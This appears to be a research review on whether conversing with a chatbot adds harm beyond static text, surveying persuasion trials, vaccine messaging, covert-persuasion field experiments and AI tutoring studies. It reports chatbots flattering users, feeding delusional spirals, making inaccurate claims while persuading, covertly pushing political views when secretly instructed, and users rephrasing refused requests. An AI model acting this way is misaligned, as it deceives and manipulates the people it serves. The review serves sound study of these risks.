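# Interactivity and AI misuse: does conversation with a chatbot raise harm beyond what fixed content can do?

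## What interactivity is and how its effect can be isolated

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Some people use chatbots to harm others, and some users are harmed themselves. Much of what a chatbot can tell a fraudster or a frightened teenager is already on the web, so the question is whether a chatbot's interactivity adds any danger of its own. A system is interactive when its output depends on what the user has said so far and the user can reply.

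Suppose someone who wants to lose ten kilos before a wedding in June searches the web for advice. The top result is a 900-word page on calories and exercise that warns against crash diets, and every visitor sees the same text. Now suppose the same person asks a chatbot instead, and the conversation runs to ten exchanges. The chatbot first asks about height, weight and health. When the user mentions a bad knee, it drops running from the plan. When later messages show that the user has mistaken a daily calorie limit for a limit per meal, it corrects the mistake. Near the end, the user complains of slow progress and asks for a lower limit. The chatbot provides one, and the user thanks it for being the only one who understands. When the conversation resumes a week later, the chatbot still has the user's weight, knee problem and new limit on record.

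A chatbot fits its replies to the user and can correct misunderstandings. The user can object or ask for more for as long as they want. The chatbot also remembers conversations from previous days and, unlike a diet page, seems to be a social partner. These features can occur separately, and any of them can help or hurt. For example, the flexibility that spared the knee also lowered the calorie limit.

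Researchers on teaching drew up a similar list before language models existed. VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007), in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, point out that a tutor in dialogue can notice when an explanation has failed, correct a misconception and fill a gap in the student's knowledge. Dialogue also holds the student's attention, which can wander during a lecture.

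There is little agreement on what "interactivity" means. One common scheme calls a message non-interactive if it is unrelated to earlier messages, reactive if it responds only to the last one, and interactive if it takes account of several earlier messages and how they relate. A search engine that treats each query separately is reactive. A chatbot is interactive because its model uses the conversation history to write each reply. A static message is a fixed text shown to a person who cannot reply to it.

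Conversations are measured in turns, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) count turns this way in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, but some studies count each side's messages separately. A single-turn safety test scores one reply to one message with no earlier conversation, while a multi-turn test scores replies within a conversation of several turns.

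### Four comparisons

How to interpret the result of a chatbot experiment depends on what the conversation is compared with. Studies use four comparisons: no contact, a static message, internet search and a human partner.

The simplest control group receives no message, as one group of parents did in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers give the control group a conversation about something irrelevant. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories, and its control participants chatted with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats versus dogs. One advantage of an irrelevant chat is that it controls for the effect of chatting itself. Both kinds of control group account for regression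 to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to drift towards the average when researchers ask the same question twice.

A difference in outcomes between people who talked with a chatbot and people who had no contact with it shows that the conversation had an effect, but not why. Costello and colleagues list interactivity, the back-and-forth of the dialogue, as one of three kinds of explanation for the effect they studied. The other two are the content of the AI's arguments and deference to the AI as an apparently neutral source.

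To isolate the effect of interactivity, researchers need to compare a conversation with a static message, ideally one with the same content, which is hard to arrange. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) is one of the few studies to include a no-conversation control, an AI-written static message and an AI dialogue in the same experiment. But the static message was 200 words long, while the dialogues averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. People in the dialogue group therefore had more time with the argument and probably saw more facts, and either could produce a difference between the groups even if being able to reply had no effect.

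Other designs separate the effects of different features of a conversation. Costello and colleagues gave one group a single message that the AI had tailored to each person's account of their belief. The message was static because readers could not reply, but it was still personalized, so the design removed only the exchange. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), a study of messages about plastic consumption, used three versions: a fixed text, a non-adaptive chat, and a chat that adapted to the individual. The difference between the fixed text and the non-adaptive chat reflects the chat format, and the difference between the two chats reflects adaptation.

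The strictest control of content comes from research on tutoring. VanLehn and colleagues describe a method in which experimenters film a tutoring session and show it to another student, who hears the whole dialogue but cannot reply. The control is imperfect because the tutor in the film is correcting someone else's mistakes, so the viewer loses instruction fitted to them as well as the chance to reply.

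Comparisons with internet search serve a more practical purpose. Researchers who worry about weapons or crime use them to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Uplift measures the effect of the whole model, because a chatbot differs from a search engine in the information it draws on, how it combines sources and the instructions its designers gave it, as well as in its ability to hold a conversation.

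A shopping experiment shows how much the designers' instructions to a chatbot can matter. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants looked for products through either a search interface or a chatbot. When the chatbot only placed sponsored items first, people chose a sponsored item 26.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than with search. When it was instructed to persuade, they chose one 55.5% of the time, even though the items were labeled "Sponsored" and participants had been told to expect promotion. A study that compared only search and the persuasive chatbot would have found a large effect that a reader could easily have attributed to conversation.

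Comparing a chatbot with a human partner measures the effect of automation rather than interactivity, because both groups hold a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues set AI models against elite competitive debaters in text chats about British policy, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the experimenters held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead fell to zero, though the debaters had by then received extra coaching. The result helps show what machines can do faster than people, but it doesn't show whether a dialogue outperforms a leaflet.

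Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with what they call human persuasion. That label can mislead, because the human was a teacher in a three-minute video and viewers could not reply to him. The video is treated here as a static message, but it also differs from the chat in medium and speaker.

### The multiplier

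With a control group, a static message and a dialogue in the same study, one number can express what conversation adds. The multiplier is the effect of the dialogue divided by the effect of the static message, each measured against the control group:

multiplier = (dialogue − control) / (static − control)

In a hypothetical experiment on a false rumour, 2% of the control group believe it, compared with 6% of people shown a static message and 10% of people who have a dialogue. The dialogue adds 8 percentage points and the static message adds 4, so the dialogue's effect is larger by a multiplier of 2. Dividing 10 by 6 would give about 1.7, which is too low because both figures include the 2% who would have believed the rumour anyway.

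A multiplier of 1 means that conversation adds nothing, and the number can fall below 1, as it did in a trial by Sehgal and colleagues. They randomised 1,297 parents of children who had not had the HPV vaccine, or whose vaccination status was unknown, to no message, a government leaflet or one of two chatbots. Parents spent at least three minutes with the leaflet or chatbot. Compared with no message, the leaflet raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, a chatbot writing in its default style by 0.48, and a chatbot that kept to short, chatty replies by 0.33. The multipliers for the two chatbots are therefore about 0.9 and 0.6.

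The uncertainty ranges for the leaflet's effect (0.36 to 0.70) and the default chatbot's (0.30 to 0.65) overlap almost entirely, so the true multiplier for that chatbot could well be above 1. The leaflet also carried the authority of a public health agency, which the chatbots lacked. But the researchers had given the chatbots each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, which made it easier to tailor their arguments. More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups, where 39 and 33 began the session without giving a final answer, compared with 9 in the leaflet group. The researchers filled in missing answers statistically, and an analysis of only the people with complete data gave similar results.

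The ratio also has weaknesses. It depends on the quality of the static message, so a chatbot will look more effective against a dull leaflet than against a good one. It also becomes unstable when the static message has almost no effect. If only 2.5% of people in the rumour experiment had believed the static message, the ratio for the same dialogue would have been 16, and a small error in the 2.5% would have changed it greatly. The ratio also depends on when the effect is measured. After 45 days, neither chatbot in the vaccine trial had a detectable effect on intentions, while the leaflet still had a modest one.

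### Effect per person and number of people

The multiplier describes the effect per participant, but total harm also depends on reach, the number of participants. If a dialogue doubles the effect per person but reaches only a quarter as many people as a static message, it does half as much total harm. A dialogue does more total harm only if its multiplier is larger than the static message's advantage in reach.

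Static messages can reach far more people than a chatbot can. Chen and colleagues follow a standard account in political science, in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. To see how many would receive a chatbot's message, they ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation. It reached 8,253 users, of whom 73 (fewer than 1%) made two or more statements to the chatbot. If all 8,253 had read a static message instead, each conversation would have needed, on average, about 113 times the effect of one reading to match the static message's total effect.

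People who scroll past a message absorb less of it than survey participants do. Chen and colleagues consulted twelve experts, whose median estimate was that a video advertisement keeps about 14% of its survey effect in the real world. Individual estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. If the static message keeps 14% of its effect and the conversation keeps all of its own, the required multiplier falls to about 16. If the static message keeps only 1%, the multiplier is little more than 1. The comparison therefore depends on how much effect the static message loses outside a paid survey, which nobody knows well, and probably also on how much the conversation loses.

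Recruitment is an obstacle for someone who wants to start conversations with strangers, but much less of one when people come to the chatbot themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. They also observe that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so reach may matter more than skill for mass persuasion. This reasoning applies poorly to weapons. A single user who succeeds could injure thousands, so the number of users is a poor guide to the total harm.

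### Misuse and harm to the user

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing for harms that build up through interaction. It distinguishes misuse, in which the user intends harm, from harm to the user, who usually did not seek it. Its example of misuse is a user who plans a biological attack with a model's help. Its example of harm to the user is someone who relies on an empathetic model for mental health support and delays seeing a professional. A third category covers users who harm others by accident, such as an employer who trusts a model's biased judgment and makes a discriminatory hire.

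Interactivity may well work differently in the two main cases. Someone attempting a difficult and dangerous task benefits from conversation much as a student does, because the chatbot can correct errors and fill gaps in their knowledge. They can also keep rephrasing a request that the model has refused. For a lonely or distressed user, who may gain no new information, the danger comes from the chatbot's warmth, memory and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest). This danger may be greatest with companion chatbots, which companies design and sell for friendship, romance or emotional support. In the worst cases, the user enters a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which the user's false beliefs and the chatbot's false statements reinforce each other.

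Scams and political manipulation do not fit neatly into either category, because the person who sets up the chatbot intends harm but the person talking to it is the target. In these cases, interactivity adds harm only if the conversation, which the target did not ask for, is more effective than a fixed message.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas and already separated "Malicious Uses" from "Human-Computer Interaction Harms". The second area covered users who trust a model too much or treat it as human, and who may then reveal private information or become open to manipulation. Under malicious uses, the paper suggested that a model could keep up a scam conversation over several rounds. According to the paper, most scams at the time opened with an automated message and switched to a human once the victim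 answered. It classed both the scams and the excessive trust as anticipated risks, not yet established as significant concerns.

Whether researchers can measure a multiplier also depends on the kind of harm. They can randomly assign people to read or discuss a political argument, but they cannot ethically try to induce a delusion or a suicidal crisis. For such harms they rely on records of real conversations or on simulated users, which are language models that play the user's part in a test conversation. A model judge, which is another language model, often scores the chatbot's replies against written criteria. These methods can show how a chatbot behaves as a conversation goes on, but they cannot yield a multiplier because they include no comparable people who read a static message instead.

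## Does a dialogue persuade more than a fixed message?

The most direct measurements of what conversation adds come from studies of political persuasion. In the largest comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, talked for 2 to 10 turns with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. In two of the three experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead.

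### The largest comparison

Dialogue was more persuasive than a fixed message in both tests. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the message and held the conversations, dialogue moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than the message did. With GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the difference was 3.60 points (52%).

If the dialogue's 2.94-point advantage is 41% of the static message's effect, the message's effect is 2.94 / 0.41, or about 7.2 points, and the dialogue's is about 10.1. The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives 6.9 points for the message and 10.5 for the dialogue, which agrees with the 10.51 points that the researchers report for conversations with that model. The dialogue's effect is therefore 1.41 times the message's in the first case and 1.52 times in the second. People who read 200 words moved about two thirds as far as people who spent an average of nine minutes in conversation.

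A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, or about 4 points. This figure covers only the conversations, so it does not show whether the multiplier grew or shrank over the month. In the vaccine trial described earlier, the leaflet's effect lasted longer than that of either chatbot.

The most persuasive conversations also tended to be less accurate. The researchers used an AI model with web access to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, but only 62% of the claims that a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made under that instruction were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The combinations of model, training and instructions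 that persuaded best moved opinions by 15.9 points. Their conversations contained 22 factual claims on average, of which about 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with roughly one inaccurate claim in a typical conversation.

The inaccuracies do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers instructed one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell slightly but its persuasiveness did not rise. The inaccuracies look more like a by-product of packing a conversation with claims. Either way, the user comes away with a changed opinion and several false beliefs.

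### Experiments that found no advantage

Smaller experiments have not found the same advantage for dialogue. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the United States, one about immigration with 1,862 people and one about politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view in one of four ways. It wrote a generic message, wrote one tailored to the person's background and politics, argued its case over six turns, or held a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the interviewer draws out a person's own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

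Most of these treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither conversation nor tailoring added a detectable amount. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. To check that the treatments differed in format and not in substance, the researchers had a model summarise the core argument each participant saw, and the summaries overlapped heavily across the four treatments. However, the conversations were brief, as participants spent between a few seconds and a few minutes on their treatment.

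The second experiment in Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, compared three formats that drew on the same list of arguments. Americans who supported or opposed lower immigration chatted with GPT-4o, chatted with another participant, or read the list. The aim was to move them towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and the human persuaders could earn a $1 bonus for succeeding. All three groups moved towards the midpoint, the readers most and the people who chatted with a human least, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

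This experiment had no untreated group, so its results can't be used to calculate a multiplier. It also excluded everyone who started at the midpoint. Random changes in answers could therefore move some participants to the midpoint, with nobody starting there to move away and offset them, so some of the movement in all three groups may have had nothing to do with persuasion. With about 280 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest advantage for dialogue. In Walter's first experiment, a persuasive chatbot reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by about 0.42 standard deviations more than a neutral one did. If a static message had reduced it by 0.30 more than the neutral chatbot, the multiplier would have been 1.4, but an experiment with groups of 280 could not reliably detect the difference of 0.12.

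Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 participants, in Hebrew, five questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Participants either read a paragraph on each question or discussed all five live on the messaging app Telegram. In both formats, the arguments came from either a person or a bot. People changed 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers after talking with the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. When the arguments came from a person, they changed 23.6% after a conversation and 21.2% after reading.

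The near-tie is weak evidence because each condition had only 50 people and the measure counts every changed answer, whether or not it moved towards the partner's view. The bot's opinions were random, so it sometimes agreed with the participant from the start. Initial disagreement often led people to change their answers, especially in live conversations. Dialogue may have steered opinions more precisely without changing more of them, but the overall percentages would not show this.

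*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled studies comparing how persuasive AI models and humans are. It found no significant difference in the models' relative persuasiveness between interactive conversations and single messages (p = .525). This doesn't tell us whether dialogue persuades more than a fixed message. Suppose that a static message moves readers 4 points whether a person or a model writes it, and that a dialogue with either moves them 8. The model's advantage over humans is zero in both formats, so a meta-analysis of this kind would find no difference between formats even though the dialogue is twice as persuasive.

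The data are also thin, with only 12 estimates from 7 studies. Two of the estimates classed as interactive conversation come from a study by Chen and colleagues where the human persuader appeared in a recorded video, so the two sides did not share a format. When Hölbling and colleagues also adjusted for the model and topic, single messages were significantly weaker than conversations, but they warn that an analysis with so many variables and so few estimates may be fitting noise. Neither result is strong evidence on whether a dialogue persuades more than a static message.

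### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they put on each side of the comparison. The vaccine trial by Sehgal and colleagues belongs with them.

| Study | Static message | Dialogue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200 words by an AI model | 7 turns and 9 minutes on average | Multipliers of 1.41 and 1.52 |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message by an AI model | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | No detectable difference |
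| Walter | A full list of fact-checked arguments | AI chat with the same list to draw on | No significant difference, text slightly ahead |
| Havin and Kleinman | One paragraph per question | Open-ended chat on Telegram | 18.4% of answers changed after text, 19.2% after chat |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Official leaflet of 589 to 680 words, at least 3 minutes | At least 3 minutes, about 820 or 370 words from the chatbot | Multipliers of about 0.9 and 0.6 |

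The studies may disagree less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 percentage points. Their static messages moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, so if dialogue were 1.41 times as persuasive, its advantage would have been only 1.0 to 1.6 points, which they could easily have missed. Their results do make it unlikely that dialogue was twice as persuasive, and they show no consistent sign of a smaller advantage.

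The choice of topic contributes to this problem. Many Americans have firm opinions on immigration and school politics, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged over hundreds of issues, many of them less prominent. Firm opinions shrink the effects of both formats, so even if the ratio between the two effects stays the same, the gap in percentage points narrows and becomes harder to detect.

Differences between models explain less. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4o, and a weaker conversationalist might gain less from dialogue. But Walter and Sehgal's team both used GPT-4o and found no advantage for dialogue, while in the British experiments dialogue with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a static message. Two versions of GPT-4o did differ by about 3.5 points in one of the British experiments. The newest models have not been tested for this advantage. Hackenburg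 and colleagues' 2026 contest between AI and elite debaters included models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it did not include a static message.

Differences in the strength of the static message fit the pattern better. Dialogue was clearly more persuasive in the experiments where it lasted nine minutes and the alternative was 200 words, which most adults can read in about a minute. It was no more persuasive than an official leaflet of about 600 words that stayed on the screen for at least three minutes. In Walter's experiment, readers saw all ten arguments on the list, five from each side of the debate, while the typical AI conversation used four of them, and the static message did at least as well as the dialogue.

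Hackenburg and colleagues write that their results "conclusively demonstrate" the greater immediate impact of conversation. That is true in comparison with a 200-word message, but the conversation might not persuade people more than nine minutes of good reading would.

### Responsiveness or quantity of facts

A dialogue could persuade more because the chatbot answers the person's objections, or because it gives them more facts than a short message can hold. Hackenburg and colleagues found considerable evidence that facts matter. Models instructed to provide information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across eight strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

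The finding that tailored messages add little, which Argyle's team also reached, leaves open how much a good answer to an objection adds to persuasion. Personalization here means giving the model information about who someone is or what they thought at the start. Responsiveness means dealing with what the person says during the conversation, and every dialogue in these experiments had it.

More telling evidence comes from three cases in which a chatbot was more conversational but less informative, and the extra back-and-forth did not make up for the lost content. In the British experiments, models that first drew out and listened to the participant's views, a method called deep canvassing, persuaded less than models with no particular strategy. In the American experiments, the motivational interviewer, which was told not to introduce new arguments, was often the weakest treatment. In the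 vaccine trial, the chatbot with short, chatty replies had more exchanges with parents than the default chatbot but wrote less than half as many words, and its estimated effect was smaller.

The contest with the debaters tests the effect of quantity more directly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, the conversations ran to 6.4 turns instead of 6.5, so participants had about as many chances to object. But the effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, from roughly 14 to roughly 10. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, some of the drop may come from the wait for replies.

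These figures also suggest that extra text has diminishing returns. The AI writes about 1,900 words in an unrestricted conversation of 6.5 turns and about 330 in a restricted one. Removing more than four fifths of the words reduced the effect by only about 30%. Without a static message of 330 words for comparison, however, it is unclear how much of the remaining effect came from the exchange.

A rough calculation also suggests that facts alone would not account for the dialogue's whole lead. If each additional claim adds 0.30 points, the lead of 2.94 points with GPT-4o corresponds to about ten extra claims. The average conversation across all the British experiments contained only 5.6 claims, and the static message presumably contained some too. The calculation is fragile because the more capable models made more claims than average, and because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies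 that also differed in other ways.

More arguments do not always help either. In Walter's AI conversations, each additional argument was associated with slightly less movement towards the midpoint. People may resent being lectured, or stubborn participants may simply have drawn more arguments from the chatbot. Participants rated the AI conversation as more enjoyable than the text and better at addressing their concerns. However, neither rating predicted a change of opinion once Walter controlled for how much people felt they had learned and how much they trusted the source.

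The importance of information may also be limited to changing opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for changing behaviour, such as signing a petition. How much people said they had learned predicted how far their attitudes moved, but not what they did. Evidence about opinions is therefore an uncertain guide to the size and cause of the multiplier for harms that depend on action.

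Alavi, Wang and colleagues came closer to holding the facts constant in a small experiment, *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026). They gave 43 people an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game about recycling or public transport. All three contained the same five arguments, each with a supporting fact. Of the 14 people who used the chatbot, 11 (79%) said that the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of the 14 (29%) who read the essay. Intention to act rose for 29% of people in each of these two groups.

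This is weak evidence that conversation adds something beyond the facts. Participants reported for themselves whether their views had changed, and those who enjoyed the chat may have overstated the change. They also spent more time with the chatbot. Essay readers could finish within a few minutes, while a conversation continued until the chatbot had covered all five facts and could last up to 25 minutes.

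A decisive experiment would vary the number of claims and the responsiveness separately. One group would read a short text with five claims, and another a long text with twenty. Two more groups would have conversations containing the same five or twenty claims, and a control group would receive nothing on the topic. If the number of claims explains the persuasion, the long text should persuade as well as the long conversation, but if responsiveness explains it, each conversation should persuade more than the text with the same claims. A final group could read a transcript of someone else's long conversation, as in the research on filmed tutoring, to test whether the chatbot has to be replying to the person it persuades. Alavi and colleagues have already shown how to control the content, using software that tracks which facts the chatbot has yet to mention.

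The harder problem is that a conversation may hold people's attention longer than a fixed message does. Most people would not read 1,900 words on a tax policy unless someone paid them to, but they may read that much in a conversation because each reply answers something they have just written. An experiment that forces both groups to spend equal time would remove this advantage. That design would suit a test of whether responsiveness makes an argument more convincing, but it would underestimate conversation's effect wherever people are free to stop reading. Even if interactivity persuades mainly by getting people to take in more facts, it still adds to the harm a persuader can do.

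### Whether people would choose to have the conversation

Some participants in the British experiments chose to keep talking. They could stop after two turns without losing pay, but conversations averaged seven. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe the need for people to engage voluntarily as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. They consider it unclear how far people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

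Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) have since tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

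The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If a monthly payment of $1,500 had been a ballot question, the covert persuasion would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

One reason for the small effect is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic. The researchers had tried to prevent this by choosing an issue linked to jobs and money and paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. When only a third of the users had encountered the topic after five weeks, they also added economic news and suggested topics to the home page.

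Covert persuasion was rare, but it also had less effect than the open conversation on the people who received it. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved their opinions by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Users with more openings for the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their opinions moved no further. The effect also did not visibly grow from week to week, as it might have if people became easier to persuade as they got used to the chatbot.

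Covert persuasion also made users somewhat more likely to find the altered chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much during the experiment. A more forceful approach would probably persuade more people but also put more of them off.

A static message could match such a small average effect without reaching many people. If the multiplier for basic income were between 1.4 and 1.5, a static message would shift its readers by about 0.25 standard deviations. If only about one person in seven read it attentively, its average effect across the whole group would equal that of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Getting even that many people to pay attention is difficult outside a survey, but a campaign can send a static message without waiting for the right moment in a conversation.

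Covert persuasion is more likely to work when the conversation is already about the subject. In an earlier part of the same study, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. Those users' attitudes became more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot has the same opportunity when users raise a topic unprompted, but few raise elections. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, for a week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in ten thousand included a request for advice on how to vote.

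## What adaptive tutoring adds to learning

The persuasion experiments could not fully separate the effect of a chatbot's responsiveness from the effect of how many facts it supplies. Education researchers have come closer. For decades they have compared tutoring with reading, often using the same content for both, and tested what people learned. Their findings matter for misuse because someone attempting a difficult, harmful task must either learn how to do it or get help along the way.

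### The tutoring loop

Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and writes 2/5. A tutor can see that the student added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. The tutor might start with a small hint, such as asking whether 2/5 is larger or smaller than 1/2, instead of explaining the whole method. If the student sees the problem but can't fix it, the tutor gives a larger hint by suggesting that the student rewrite 1/2 and 1/3 as sixths. The student tries again, and the tutor learns from the new answer whether the hint was enough. This cycle of attempt, diagnosis, hint and new attempt is the tutoring loop.

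A textbook can contain the same explanation, and a good one warns against adding the bottom numbers. But its author cannot know which mistake a particular reader will make. A student who finds the common denominator but leaves the top numbers unchanged, and so writes 2/6, needs a different hint. Readers have to work out which warning applies to them, and those who most need a warning may be the least able to recognise their mistake.

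A chatbot can run this loop, but many do not. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. The system explicitly estimated what the student knew in only 20 of them, and used that estimate to choose its next action in 14 of those 20. Only 10 studies measured how much people learned, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. One system, Ruffle&Riley, engaged students more than reading did, but they did not learn significantly more in the short term.

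### How fine the interaction needs to be

Tutoring software existed long before language models, and it varies in how often it gives the student feedback. With answer-based software, the student solves the problem on paper and enters only the result. Step-based software responds to each line of working, and substep-based software also asks about the reasoning behind a line. VanLehn (2012) describes a common belief that more frequent interaction makes tutoring more effective.

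Kurt VanLehn tested that belief in a 2011 review of experiments on human and computer tutoring. The review's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013), defines "no tutoring" as teaching the same content without tutoring. Human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations, step-based software by 0.76 and answer-based software by 0.31, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. An effect of 0.79 would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 79th. This effect is large, but well below the 2 standard deviations that research from 1984 had suggested for expert human tutors.

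Giving feedback on steps rather than answers more than doubled the benefit, but replacing step-based software with a human tutor, who can discuss anything, added only 0.03. VanLehn called this the interaction plateau. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* illustrates it with physics homework. A student who can call a human tutor should learn about as much as one whose software helps with each step, and both should learn more than a student who types final answers into a website that marks them right or wrong. A plausible explanation is that a student who gets feedback only on the final answer has to search the whole solution for the error, while feedback on each step narrows the search to one line and leaves little for conversation to add.

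*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a meta-analysis of 50 evaluations, found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching. The gain depended greatly on whether evaluators used locally developed or standardised tests, which suggests that measured gains are larger when the test closely matches the lesson.

In a 2007 study, VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues ran seven physics experiments in which all the students covered the same content, some in dialogue with a tutor and others in a less interactive form such as a text. Dialogue was reliably better when beginners studied material written for more advanced students, but it had no reliable advantage when the material matched the students' level. Conversation may therefore help most when the available text is too hard for the reader, as it is for an untrained person trying to follow specialist literature.

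### Trials of language-model tutors

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran one of the best-known trials of AI tutoring in a Harvard physics course in 2023. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reported their preliminary results for 194 students. Each student took one lesson in class and another at home with a custom AI tutor. Half the students started with the class and half with the tutor. The mean test score was 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. Gains were about twice as large with the AI, which implies a mean score of about 2.8 before the lessons.

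According to the broadcaster KQED, students worked on the same activities in both settings, and Kestin gave the AI tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. He also told it to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The class was interactive too, with students working through problems together and getting feedback from the instructor. The trial therefore compares individual feedback at the student's own pace with feedback to a group, and cannot show how either compares with reading.

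*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in five British secondary schools that compared static written hints with tutoring by chat. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, answered multiple-choice mathematics questions on Eedi's learning platform. Those who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and a human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before it was sent. The human tutors approved 76% of these messages after changing at most a character or two.

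The written hint was a strong alternative to tutoring because it addressed the specific wrong answer the pupil had chosen. It lacked only the follow-up, in which the tutor checks whether the hint worked and tries another if it didn't.

| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
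| At least one question on the topic after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The AI tutor's lead over the hint was about 28 percentage points on the question the pupil had just discussed, but only 10 points on the next topic. The human tutors' lead fell from about 26 points to 4.5. Much of the immediate advantage came from helping pupils through a particular question and didn't carry over to a new one. Because the trial had no group without help, we can't calculate how many times more effective tutoring was than a hint. A chat probably also took longer than reading a hint.

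Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, held time constant by giving all 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool as well as ordinary sources, and the rest could use only ordinary sources. Both groups then took a test without any help. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were ahead by 3.9 points, a difference that chance could explain.

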